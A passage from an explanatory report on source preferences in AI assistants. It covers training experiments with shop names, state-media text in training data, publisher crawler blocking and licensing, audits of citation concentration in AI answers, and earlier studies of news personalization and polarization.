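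A model may instead learn to use a source's name as a shortcut for judging quality. *Source Preference in the Wild* tested this with invented shops. The researchers trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products, always rewarding them for choosing the product that better met the request. They varied only how often the better product carried a particular shop's name.

When that shop had the better product in half of the pairs, the models showed no preference for it afterwards. When it had the better product in 80% of the pairs, the models later chose it 70–75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. When it had the better product in 20%, they chose it 24–29% of the time. No one had rewarded the models for choosing the shop itself. News preferences could arise in a similar way if the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer those that rely on well-known outlets,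 but the experiment did not test this.

The same process can reduce a preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally suitable. After training in which Amazon had the better product in half the pairs, they chose it 50–52% of the time. A company would need to know which names to balance, though, and could overcorrect. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, the models chose it as little as 18% of the time.

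Preconceptions can also fill in for missing information. When a user set a price limit and the listings gave no prices, models sometimes justified choosing a preferred retailer by claiming that it usually had low prices. The researchers tried three remedies on pairs of equally suitable products: adding the same price to both listings, telling the model that the web address had no relation to price, and telling it that the disfavoured retailer usually had low prices. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred retailer.

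| Model | No remedy | Same price added | Told the address is irrelevant | Told the disfavoured retailer is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Supplying the missing price helped every model, though some only slightly. Telling the models to disregard the address hardly helped, much like telling them not to be biased in the news test. Praising the disfavoured retailer worked better, but it replaced one preconception with another and required knowing beforehand which retailer the model disfavoured.

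### State media in training data

A source can also influence a model without being named or cited. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how text from Chinese state media reaches models. They searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for long passages that matched news scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. About 1.6% of the documents matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of this text had spread elsewhere on the web.

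Commercial developers don't disclose their full training data. But several OpenAI and Anthropic models could complete 3% to almost 10% of phrases typical of state media when given the first ten words, which suggests that they had seen such text in training.

To test whether this text could change a model's answers, the researchers continued training Llama 2, an openly available model, on scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics had a weaker effect, so Chinese coverage of these topics in general cannot fully explain the result.

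Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English, with both answers translated into one language. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to the Chinese government 75% of the time. Waight and colleagues then examined 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and other differences between countries could contribute to it.

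This influence could give everyone who asks in the same language the same slant, with the slant differing between languages. Changing the list of preferred sources may not remove it, since an assistant can cite an independent newspaper and still use wording or assumptions it learned from state media.

### What providers and publishers decide

Some apparent preferences come from limits on what an assistant searches or can open. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* reports that the share of ChatGPT's background searches restricted to a named site rose from about 0.3% to 23% when GPT-5.6 became the default model. A separate analysis using OpenAI's developer interface found such restrictions in 64% of searches. The restrictions were often to government sites, established brands, review platforms or Reddit. In one batch of about 20 legal questions,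 ChatGPT cited only government sites.

The article's author suspects that OpenAI uses these restrictions to avoid spam, but acknowledges that cost and speed could also explain them. A site outside the restriction cannot compete, however good its page is. The model can also guess the wrong address. When it looked for a startup called Census, it searched census.com, an unused domain that was for sale, instead of the company's real site.

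Many publishers use robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages automated visitors, or crawlers, may read. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that, among news sites with such a file, 60% of reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. When reputable publishers block crawlers, less reliable material makes up more of what those crawlers can still read.

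A publisher's instructions work only if the AI company follows them. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) asked AI services to open pages on websites the researchers controlled. Anthropic's system checked robots.txt before almost every visit, but OpenAI's and xAI's never requested it. The tests covered only pages that a model opens while answering a user, so a block might still keep a publisher out of the search index that supplies an assistant's candidate pages. Publishers can also disappear from answers unintentionally, because none of the services could read text that loads only through JavaScript.

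Blocking seems to have had a large effect on British news. For *Revealed* (2026), the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI tools with personalization switched off and analysed more than 2,500 links. The table combines figures from *Revealed* with others from the same research reported in Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). The figures for Google's AI Overviews cover only the 61 questions that produced an overview.

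| Tool | Answers that cited the BBC | Most cited news brand | That brand's share of news links |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | *The Guardian* | 27% |
| Gemini | 0% | *The Guardian* | 37% |
| AI Overviews | 52.5% | BBC | 41% |
| Perplexity | 36% | BBC | 31% |

*The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while *The Telegraph* appeared in 4%, GB News in 3%, *The Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. On average, each tool's leading news brand had four times as many links as the next.

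The BBC had tried to block AI companies from using its content. IPPR concluded that ChatGPT appeared to comply with the block, but Perplexity cited the BBC anyway. According to Tobitt, publishers could withdraw from Gemini at the time, but could not leave AI Overviews without affecting their place in Google Search. The BBC was the leading news brand in both tools that cited it, and *The Guardian* led in the two that did not, so access to the BBC probably explains much of the difference between the tools. The research dates from October and November 2025, and these patterns can change quickly.

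Licensing deals could matter too. Under one such deal, OpenAI pays *The Guardian* to use its journalism in ChatGPT. But *The Guardian* was also the leading news brand in Google's Gemini, which the OpenAI deal does not explain.

Larger datasets raise the same difficulty. OtterlyAI and PressRanger, two companies that sell marketing services, found that ChatGPT cited pages from publishers with OpenAI deals an average of 10.2 times each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from other publishers. Across all seven AI platforms combined, the gap was 46%. If the deals caused this gap, it should be noticeably larger on ChatGPT, unless ChatGPT supplied most of the citations in the combined figure.

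*Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?*, a study by the marketing company BuzzStream, found that OpenAI's partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations, a larger share than of other platforms' news citations. But seven of the ten most cited news sites in the study overall were OpenAI partners, so OpenAI may have made deals with outlets that assistants would have cited often anyway.

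If licensing does increase citations, smaller publishers will be at a disadvantage. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes individual deals as inaccessible to most publishers, including local ones. Some larger publishers are working collectively. Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies* describes how SPUR, a group founded by British news organizations including the BBC and *The Guardian*, is developing shared technical standards and a licensing framework.

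### When a user chooses a source the model disfavours

No published study has measured which news outlets a current assistant disfavours and then tested what happens when a user selects one. Several similar experiments suggest that a stated preference helps a disfavoured source but may not put it on equal terms with a favoured one.

The previous section's experiment with publishers in an assistant's memory gives the most encouraging evidence. But even when its memory included a preference for a right-leaning publisher, GPT-6 Luna left that publisher out of its top three citations in 42% of answers. Without the preference, it rarely put such publishers in the top three. That may reflect a latent preference against them, or the search may have returned few suitable pages from them.

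The shopping experiment tested sources that the models were known to disfavour. Even after the researchers told the models that the disfavoured retailer usually had low prices, four of the five chose the rival they preferred at least 74% of the time. However, the researchers only made a claim about prices, and a user's direct request to favour the retailer might have worked better.

In an older experiment, *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) asked three small models to support or refute political claims using ten named outlets: four left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning. ChatGPT and Claude clearly favoured the left-leaning outlets. Each model gave 1,920 responses, and 168 from ChatGPT, 335 from Gemini and 710 from Claude named a source that was not on the list. The models could not search the web and invented most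 of their headlines, so today's assistants that search the web may follow a list more closely.

Telling an assistant about one's politics seems to affect its choice of sources less than naming an outlet does. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) tested three AI search models on political questions in the United States and Japan. The user's ideology had no consistent effect on which sources the models cited. A conservative user who wants more conservative sources may therefore have to name them.

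Under the preference formula, the same setting could leave one user's chosen source well above average and another's still slightly below it. Suppose a user's choice adds 0.6 to a source's rating, with $\nu$ again equal to 2. A source that starts at 0.6 would rise from 15 points above average to 29, while one that starts at −0.7 would rise from 17 points below average to about 2 below.

If assistants work this way, their shared preferences would limit how much users' different choices could widen the range of sources seen across all readers. Restricting answers to the user's chosen outlet would avoid this problem, but it would also exclude every other outlet.

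## How narrow are the sources behind AI answers?

Controlled tests show which sources a model favours from a fixed set, but not how narrow its sources are when it searches the live web. To measure that, researchers put hundreds or thousands of questions to working assistants and count the sites they cite. The results seem to conflict. Some audits found that assistants relied heavily on a few outlets, while another found that assistants cited a wider range of sites than appeared in Google's ordinary results. Much of the conflict comes from what each audit counted and what it compared the count with.

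### How many sites one answer cites

An AI answer usually cites fewer sites than a page of search results lists. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search products with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most of them based on topics trending that summer. On average, the AI products cited 4.3 pages from 3.4 sites, while the first page of Google or Bing results listed 10.3 pages from 7.3 sites. xAI's Grok cited no website in 82% of its answers, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

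Huang and colleagues found a similar gap. OpenAI's model with search cited a median of three sources per answer, compared with nine or ten results from Google. AI Overviews appeared for 58% of the queries and cited an average of seven sources.

These numbers depend on how companies design their products. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four assistants 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the assistants' public websites and collected 2,848 answers. ChatGPT cited nearly 15 pages per answer, while Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini cited seven or eight.

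Comparing an AI answer with a page of search results may exaggerate how much variety of sources each reader loses. Someone who searches on Google sees seven sites but may open only one or two, whereas an AI answer can combine material from every site it cites.

### A few large outlets and a long tail

Researchers estimate the range of sources across readers by pooling citations from many answers. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from Search Arena, a website where people compare two AI search models' answers to their own questions. The data covers March to May 2025 and 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Only 9% of the citations led to news outlets.

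Within that 9%, OpenAI's models relied on far fewer outlets than the others did. Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press (AP) 12.2%. The last column of the table comes from the 20 largest shares that Yang lists for each provider. For Google and Perplexity, those shares give only a minimum.

| Provider | News outlets cited | Share of the 20 most cited | Gini index | Effective number of outlets |
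|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 | about 12 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 | at least 75 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 | at least 85 |

Perplexity's Gini index is roughly midway between OpenAI's and Google's, but its citations were spread much more widely than OpenAI's, as measured by the effective number. Perplexity's models cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice. As in the first section's example, that long tail raises the Gini index without making the leading outlets more dominant.

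Models from the same provider cited much the same news outlets. Yang measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 when two models have no outlets in common and 1 when each outlet makes up the same share of both models' citations. Models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different providers between 0.11 and 0.58.

Only 0.3% to 1.2% of the news citations, depending on the provider, went to right-leaning outlets, meaning those whose links Republicans shared much more often than Democrats did on Twitter. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5% to 26.3%, and most of the rest went to outlets near the centre. These figures can't show whether the models passed over right-leaning coverage, because there is no count of the suitable articles each side had published. AI search may not be unusual in this respect. Using different ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that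 the sites returned by Google and Bing also leaned left on average.

Users did not seem to mind which outlets the answers cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the voter picked a winner, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets predicted the winner, but longer answers tended to win. Many voters may never have looked at the links. Companies that tune their assistants to votes like these have little incentive to make them cite a wider range of outlets.

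Allaham and Diakopoulos counted all kinds of sites, not just news, and found a similar distribution. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of sites were cited only once. Wikipedia was the most cited site, with 3.6% of citations. The Gini index was 0.65 for ChatGPT, 0.60 for Gemini, 0.56 for Perplexity and 0.49 for Copilot, but 0.68 for all four combined.

The four assistants together appear more concentrated than any one of them because of a quirk of the Gini index, which can rise when citations are pooled even if the effective number of sources rises too. Suppose one assistant cites site A twice and site B once, and another cites A twice and C once. Each has an effective number of 1.8 and a Gini index of 0.17 by Yang's formula, which leaves out the scaling step in the first section's version. Together they cite A four times and B and C once each, so the Gini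 index rises to 0.33 and the effective number rises to 2. The shares the researchers report imply an effective number of more than 90 sites for the four assistants together, which is hardly a monoculture, at least when every website counts as a separate source.

Counting websites can make the range of sources look narrower than it is. The second most cited site, with 3.3% of citations, was PubMed Central, a US government archive of papers from thousands of medical and scientific journals. The researchers classed it as a government source, but two papers in it may come from unconnected teams that disagree.

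The less-cited sites may be less varied than their number suggests, because some of their pages appear to be AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector of AI-written text on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, and it classified about 16% as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. About 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites. The true share of AI-generated pages may be higher, because the detector missed nearly a third of the articles in a test set from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If a few language models wrote many of these pages, the pages may repeat the same claims and mistakes at hundreds of addresses. The researchers did not check how similar the pages were.

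### Citations compared with what people read

An assistant's citations might be concentrated only because the news market is. Carragher and Carley tested this by comparing assistants' citations with visits to the same outlets, country by country. They took citation counts from Ahrefs, a marketing-data company that records which sites assistants cite when answering questions from Google's "People Also Ask" box. They divided the HHI of the citations by the HHI of the visits. A ratio above 1 means an assistant's citations are more concentrated than people's visits.

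All five assistants had a median ratio above 1. The owner figures combine outlets owned by the same company and cover the 54 countries with enough ownership data (53 for Gemini).

| Assistant | Median ratio, by outlet | Countries where citations were more concentrated than traffic | Median ratio, by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 65 of 76 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 59 of 76 | 1.33 |
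| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 60 of 76 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 61 of 76 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 51 of 76 | 1.11 |

Dividing the effective number of outlets people visit by an assistant's ratio gives the effective number of outlets it cites. In a country where people spread their visits over the equivalent of eight outlets, Gemini, with a ratio of 2.08, would spread its citations over the equivalent of fewer than four. Grok, with a ratio of 1.23, would spread its citations over the equivalent of six and a half.

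Grouping sources by owner lowered the ratio for every assistant, but it stayed above 1. The ratio fell because traffic is already concentrated by owner, so citations can add less concentration. Ratios also tended to be higher where ownership was less concentrated, so the countries with the most varied news markets stood to lose the most variety.

Part of the excess may come from small numbers. Suppose an assistant picked its $n$ citations at random, in exact proportion to each outlet's share of traffic $p_i$. By chance, the citation shares $\hat{p}_i$ would still come out more concentrated than the traffic:

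$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \hat{p}_i^{\,2}\right] = \sum_i p_i^2 + \frac{1 - \sum_i p_i^2}{n}$$

With a traffic HHI of 1,500 and 50 citations, the expected HHI of the citations is 1,670, or 1.11 times the traffic HHI, which matches Grok's ratio for owners. Chance can't easily explain Gemini's ratio for outlets, because a country would need to have only about six citations for chance to double the HHI. However, the formula treats every citation as an independent draw, and real answers cite outlets in clusters.

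Language is another possible cause, because the Ahrefs questions are mostly in English. An assistant answering in English about Poland might cite the few Polish outlets that publish in English, regardless of what Poles read. Carragher and Carley therefore repeated the comparison using only English-language outlets, which left 16 countries. Citations remained more concentrated than traffic in 14 of them.

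This result is compatible with the seemingly contrary findings of Zhang and colleagues, who measured a lower Gini index for all six AI products than for Google and Bing. They also found that 37% of all the sites in their data appeared only in AI answers and 38% appeared in both AI answers and ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues compared AI citations with the links that search engines show and counted every kind of site, while Carragher and Carley compared them with the outlets people visit and counted only news. Assistants can therefore cite a wider spread of sites than Google lists but a narrower spread of news outlets than the public reads.

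The lower Gini figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. Only Gemini and Grok differed significantly from both search engines, and those two products most often gave no citations. When a product gives fewer citations, more of the sites it cites appear just once, which tends to even out the counts.

### State media and the language of the question

In the mostly English data, Carragher and Carley found no sign that assistants favour state-controlled media. They found a different pattern in Search Arena, where 40% of the questions are in languages other than English. They looked at cases where people asked in their country's main language and the assistant cited that country's own outlets, a total of 2,961 citations from 16 countries.

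Assistants cited state-controlled outlets almost exactly in proportion to their traffic, at 1.01 times their share, but cited commercial outlets of similar size at only 0.61 times theirs. Relative to traffic, assistants therefore cited state media 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial outlets. When users asked in English instead, state media's share of the citations to these countries' outlets fell from 16.7% to 6.0%.

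Russia and China account for most of the effect. Questions in Russian led to 5.3 times as many citations of Russian state media as questions in English, and questions in Chinese led to 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state media. A Russian speaker and an English speaker who use the same assistant may see quite different sources on the same subject, but the effect would push Russian speakers toward the same sources as each other. Training text can have a similar effect on answers that cite no state media, as the previous section described.

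English-speaking users see state media too. *voters are using ai to fact check* reports Forum AI's finding that about 15% of chatbot answers, and 35% of answers on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when asked what form of government the United States has. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them.

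### Five models and 35 Senate races

Pooled figures can hide large differences between answers to the same question. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models one open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races. They repeated this every day from 17 October to election day, 3 November 2026, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Two models answering the same question on the same day usually shared less than a tenth of their sources.

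The models differed first in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and concentrated on positions. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either. More than half of its citations were to news, and much of the rest were to Wikipedia and polls.

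Among news outlets, GPT relied most on AP, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok on *The New York Times*. Some of these differences may be smaller than they appear, because Yahoo republishes articles from other news organizations, including AP, and a story on Yahoo and the original on AP's site would count as two sources.

Such differences give the electorate some protection against monoculture, but only if voters use different assistants. If most voters used GPT, AP would be the leading news source for most AI answers about the election, however much Grok preferred *The New York Times*.

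### When one obscure site fills a gap

Little-known outlets can also dominate answers. When few journalists cover a race, a small site that writes about it constantly may supply much of what an assistant finds.

NewsGuard's audit of partisan sites that pose as local news, mentioned earlier, shows how often this can happen. The analysts, quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), based their prompts on recent coverage by 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. The 48% figure therefore applies to subjects those sites had written about, not to election questions in general.

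Each of the seven chatbots answered 24 prompts. ChatGPT cited one of the partisan sites in 17 of its answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in nine and Grok in seven. With only 24 prompts each, the smaller gaps may be due to chance. In 13 of the 168 answers, a partisan site was the only source cited in the text, though other sources appeared in a list at the end. The left-leaning sites appeared three times as often as the right-leaning ones. The analysts thought this might be because the left-leaning sites published far more.

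Novaknown describes two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race, *The Alaska Independent* and *The Alaska Navigator*. American Independent Media is behind the first, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned political group, is behind the second. The names reveal little about these backers, so a count of outlets would record two local newspapers.

In tests by *The Washington Post*, several assistants came to rely on the same obscure website. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the results for the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man built with AI. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first preferred established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. A mistake on the site could reach users of three competing assistants.

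But assistants don't all have the same weakness. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT picked up material from sites of unknown origin that targeted important House races, while Google's products avoided promoting those sites.

A national or global measure would miss most of the concentration on individual topics. A site may receive a tiny share of all citations yet be the main source for everyone who asks about a particular Senate race.

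### Similar rankings, different pages

Assistants share few sources on a given question, but they broadly agree on which outlets to cite most. For each country, Carragher and Carley ranked news outlets by how often each assistant cited them. The median correlation between two assistants' rankings was 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

Some agreement is to be expected, because all assistants tend to cite popular outlets. The correlation between an assistant's ranking and the ranking by traffic was about 0.51. If popularity were all that two assistants had in common, their rankings should correlate at roughly

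$$0.51 \times 0.51 \approx 0.26$$

The actual figure is much higher, so something besides popularity must also lead the assistants to favor the same outlets. Possible causes include the latent preferences described in the previous section, similar search indexes, and some outlets publishing more articles that answer people's questions. Errors in the traffic estimates could also lower the expected figure. But for popularity alone to explain a correlation of 0.65, each assistant's ranking would have to correlate at about 0.81 with true popularity.

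Yang's low similarity scores between providers are consistent with this, because the two measures weight outlets differently. A rank correlation gives every outlet the same weight, while cosine similarity depends mostly on the outlets with the largest shares. Here is an invented example with two assistants and five outlets.

| Outlet | Share of assistant 1's citations | Share of assistant 2's citations |
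|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 8% |
| B | 15% | 70% |
| C | 8% | 15% |
| D | 4% | 4% |
| E | 3% | 3% |

The rank correlation is 0.70 because both assistants put A, B and C above D and E. The cosine similarity is only 0.34 because each assistant gives most of its citations to a different outlet. Real assistants also seem to rank largely the same outlets near the bottom but differ in which outlet they cite most.

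Two assistants with identical preferences can still have a small overlap on individual questions. Suppose 40 pages would serve equally well and each assistant picks five at random. On average, they would have 0.6 pages in common out of about nine different pages, an overlap of less than 7%. Over thousands of questions, though, the two assistants would cite each outlet about equally often. Chance also plays a part in practice. In the repeated runs described in the first section, the same model gathered noticeably different candidate pages each time.

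A mistake in one article will often reach the users of only one assistant, because the others cite different pages. But an outlet that ranks low with one assistant probably ranks low with the rest, so users can't expect to find it by switching assistants.

The audits are inconsistent about which assistant has the narrowest sources. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated in Yang's data, as was ChatGPT in Allaham and Diakopoulos's, but ChatGPT had the second-lowest ratio by outlet in Carragher and Carley's. Copilot was the least concentrated of four assistants in one audit and the second most concentrated of five in another. The audits used different questions, dates and kinds of site, and the companies kept changing their products between audits.

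### From the citation list to the text

Even a varied list of sources can lead to a narrow answer. To see which sources shaped the text, Huang and colleagues split each answer into single factual statements and used a language model to estimate whether passages from the cited pages supported them. Wikipedia contributed more than expected and social media less. In AI Overviews, pages with a negative tone were also under-represented, by 13.8 percentage points, while tone had no clear effect in OpenAI's model. If critical articles tend to have a negative tone, an AI Overview could cite them without including their criticism.

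The scoring method largely explains why both systems also seemed to underuse short pages, by 17.7 points in AI Overviews and 13.4 in OpenAI's model. The researchers scored each page by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages that might match. When they used the average passage instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Forum posts are often short, so the same problem may explain part of the gap for social media.

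Answers can also present their sources' views with too little doubt. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's model used 40% fewer tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", when it searched the web than when it answered from memory. Words expressing certainty declined less. They did not compare the answers' wording with the cited pages, so they can't tell how much doubt the model removed. But a reader who sees fewer signs of doubt has less reason to suspect that other sources disagree.

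None of the large audits measured the range of views directly, and citation counts are only a rough proxy for it. The counts also leave out pages that influenced an answer but weren't cited. Zhang and colleagues point out that an assistant may process many pages before choosing which to show. The ChatGPT models described in the first section gathered far more pages than they cited. Their answers could therefore reflect a wider range of material than the citations suggest, though readers wouldn't know where to find the uncited material.

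Like most audits of AI citations, these barely cover sources that users choose. They describe the default answer, which is the starting point for any source-preference feature. The same preference could have a larger effect on a short list of citations than on a long one. If an assistant adds one link to a user's favourite outlet, that link makes up a fifth of the list when the default answer cites four pages, but a sixteenth when it cites 15.

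## Did earlier tools for choosing and personalising news narrow what people saw?

The audits covered only uncustomized answers. News sites, search engines and social media feeds have offered customization for much longer, so they provide the best record of what happens when readers pick their sources or a system picks for them.

In *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016) distinguish self-selected personalization, in which people choose what they receive, from pre-selected personalization, in which an algorithm chooses for them. A list of trusted sources is self-selected, while a preference that an assistant infers from past chats is pre-selected. Their review of the research at the time found little reason to worry about filter bubbles. Later experiments are larger and give a more complicated picture.

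### A news site that readers could customize

In 2017 Ivan Dylko, Igor Dolgov and colleagues published an experiment that compared the two kinds of personalization. Newswise's *Research shows technology may help speed political polarization* reports that they surveyed 600 students at New Mexico State University about their politics, then invited them a month later to comment on a new political news website. The students did not know the two requests were connected. According to Pacific Standard's *Another Way Facebook and Google May Be Undermining Democracy*, 93 of them took part. Each browsed the site for five minutes while the researchers recorded clicks and reading time.

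The researchers randomly gave each student one of four versions of the site. One had no customization. Another let students choose the ideology of their sources. A third secretly sorted the articles to suit each student's survey answers, and the fourth combined the secret sorting with settings the student could change.

University at Buffalo's *Study finds customized content on political websites hurts democracy* (2017) reports that customization led students to read more that agreed with their views and less that challenged them. Secret sorting had a stronger effect than the students' own choices, and political moderates responded most. The researchers suggested that people like to think of themselves as fair-minded, so they will occasionally read the other side if they have to reject it deliberately, and that automatic sorting spares them the discomfort of doing so.

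Dylko, Dolgov and colleagues reported in a follow-up paper, *Impact of Customizability Technology on Political Polarization* (2018), that giving users control weakened the effect of the automatic sorting but did not reverse it. Dolgov told Newswise that students who could change a pre-sorted site might look up one or two opposing opinions but generally customized away from them. The paper also linked customization to more polarized attitudes, with one-sided reading as the connecting step.

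These results are suggestive, but the sample was very small. With $n$ people in each of two groups, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% threshold is about

$$2.8\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

standard deviations. Four equal groups of about 23 students give 0.83, which is a large effect by the standards of social science. To detect that user control changes the effect of automatic sorting, an experiment of this size would need that change to be about 1.2 standard deviations. Small experiments that do reach significance also tend to exaggerate the effect. The order of the results, with automatic sorting strongest, is therefore less certain than the finding that customization narrowed what students read.

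The students who customized the site chose an ideology, whereas someone who adds the BBC to a list of favourites may only want reliable reporting. But the students made their choice minutes before they read. Dylko's team suggested that sites could discourage filtering by making users choose their filters again every time they check the news, but source-preference features save the choice. If the fair-mindedness explanation is right, a saved list may become more like automatic sorting over the years, because its owner stops noticing that it leaves anything out.

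### When choosing an outlet made views less extreme

Donghee Jo, an economist, found that letting people choose their outlets could reduce polarization. He reported the experiment in a working paper, "Better the Devil You Know", and in his doctoral thesis, *Essays in political economy of media and communication* (Jo, 2018). He built a news app in South Korea that gave each user one article a day on a randomly selected policy issue for about two weeks. Some users could choose which outlet's article to read, while others got one from a random outlet. The app regularly asked users to mark their position on the issue with a slider.

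Users who chose their outlets changed their views more than those who didn't, but were less likely to end up with radical ones. They had mostly picked outlets that shared their politics, according to Northeastern University's *Social media echo chambers aren’t making the US more politically polarized*. Jo attributes this moderation to people knowing how their usual outlets slant the news. A liberal who reads *The New York Times* can allow for its liberal leanings, but may struggle to separate fact from politics on Fox News.

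A simple version of the argument treats the truth about an issue as a number $\theta$. An outlet reports $\theta + b + \varepsilon$, where $b$ is its slant and $\varepsilon$ is ordinary error. The reader subtracts the slant they expect and then moves part of the way from their old opinion to the corrected report. The best fraction to move is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

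where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the reader's uncertainty about the issue, $\sigma_b^2$ their uncertainty about the outlet's slant, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ the variance of the ordinary error. What matters is how well the reader knows the slant, however large it is.

Suppose $\sigma_\theta^2$ is 1 and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is 0.25. If the reader knows the outlet well and $\sigma_b^2$ is 0.25, then $w$ is two thirds. If the outlet is unfamiliar and $\sigma_b^2$ is 1.75, $w$ falls to one third. When two readers' opinions start 2 points apart, the gap shrinks on average to about 0.67 if each reads a familiar outlet, even if the two outlets lean in opposite directions, but only to about 1.33 if each reads an unfamiliar one.

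The argument fails if readers misjudge the slant. Someone who thinks a partisan outlet is neutral won't correct for its slant, and two such readers who favour opposing outlets can end up further apart than they began. The argument also concerns only how well people interpret what they read. An outlet can mislead by never covering a story, and readers can't correct for that omission if they don't know the story exists.

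The evidence for the effect is also modest. The registry entry for the experiment in *Selective Exposure and Political Polarization* (Jo, 2019) shows that 1,420 people's reading contributed to the study, but the comparison between groups included 367. Of these, 97 chose outlets by name, 42 chose without seeing names, and 228 had no choice. A coding error placed nearly every outlet close to the political centre on the app's scale, so Jo merged seven planned groups into these three. He also counted a view as extreme only if the user pushed the slider all the way to one end, so someone who moved from 100% to 98% no longer counted as holding an extreme view.

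In both Jo's experiment and Dylko's, people who could choose tended to pick like-minded material. Dylko's team linked one-sided reading to more polarized attitudes, but Jo's users who chose their outlets were less likely to hold radical views. Familiarity may explain the difference, since Dylko's students had only five minutes on a new website, whereas Jo's users could pick outlets they already knew. If so, people who choose like-minded outlets can read more narrowly and still end up with more moderate opinions, provided they recognize the outlets' slant. Narrower reading doesn't by itself show that people's beliefs have become more extreme. It may still be a problem, since people with moderate views can be badly informed.

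### Search engines showed most people the same outlets

Outside experiments, Google seems to have personalized news very little. *Burst of the Filter Bubble?* tested the German edition of Google News in two exploratory studies, one of explicit personalization, based on preferences that users state, and one of implicit personalization, based on what Google learns from their behaviour. Implicit personalization had small effects on the variety of content, but the researchers otherwise found no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. They also found that Google News over-represented some outlets and under-represented others that many people visited.

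Google gave readers a similarly lopsided selection of stories whatever their politics. This matters for monoculture because the absence of personal filter bubbles did not widen the range of news across readers.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) reports what people saw during their ordinary searches. Several hundred American volunteers installed a browser extension that saved about 330,000 pages of their Google results during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The researchers also tracked which results the volunteers opened and what they visited elsewhere on the web.

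Each news site has a score from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table shows the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
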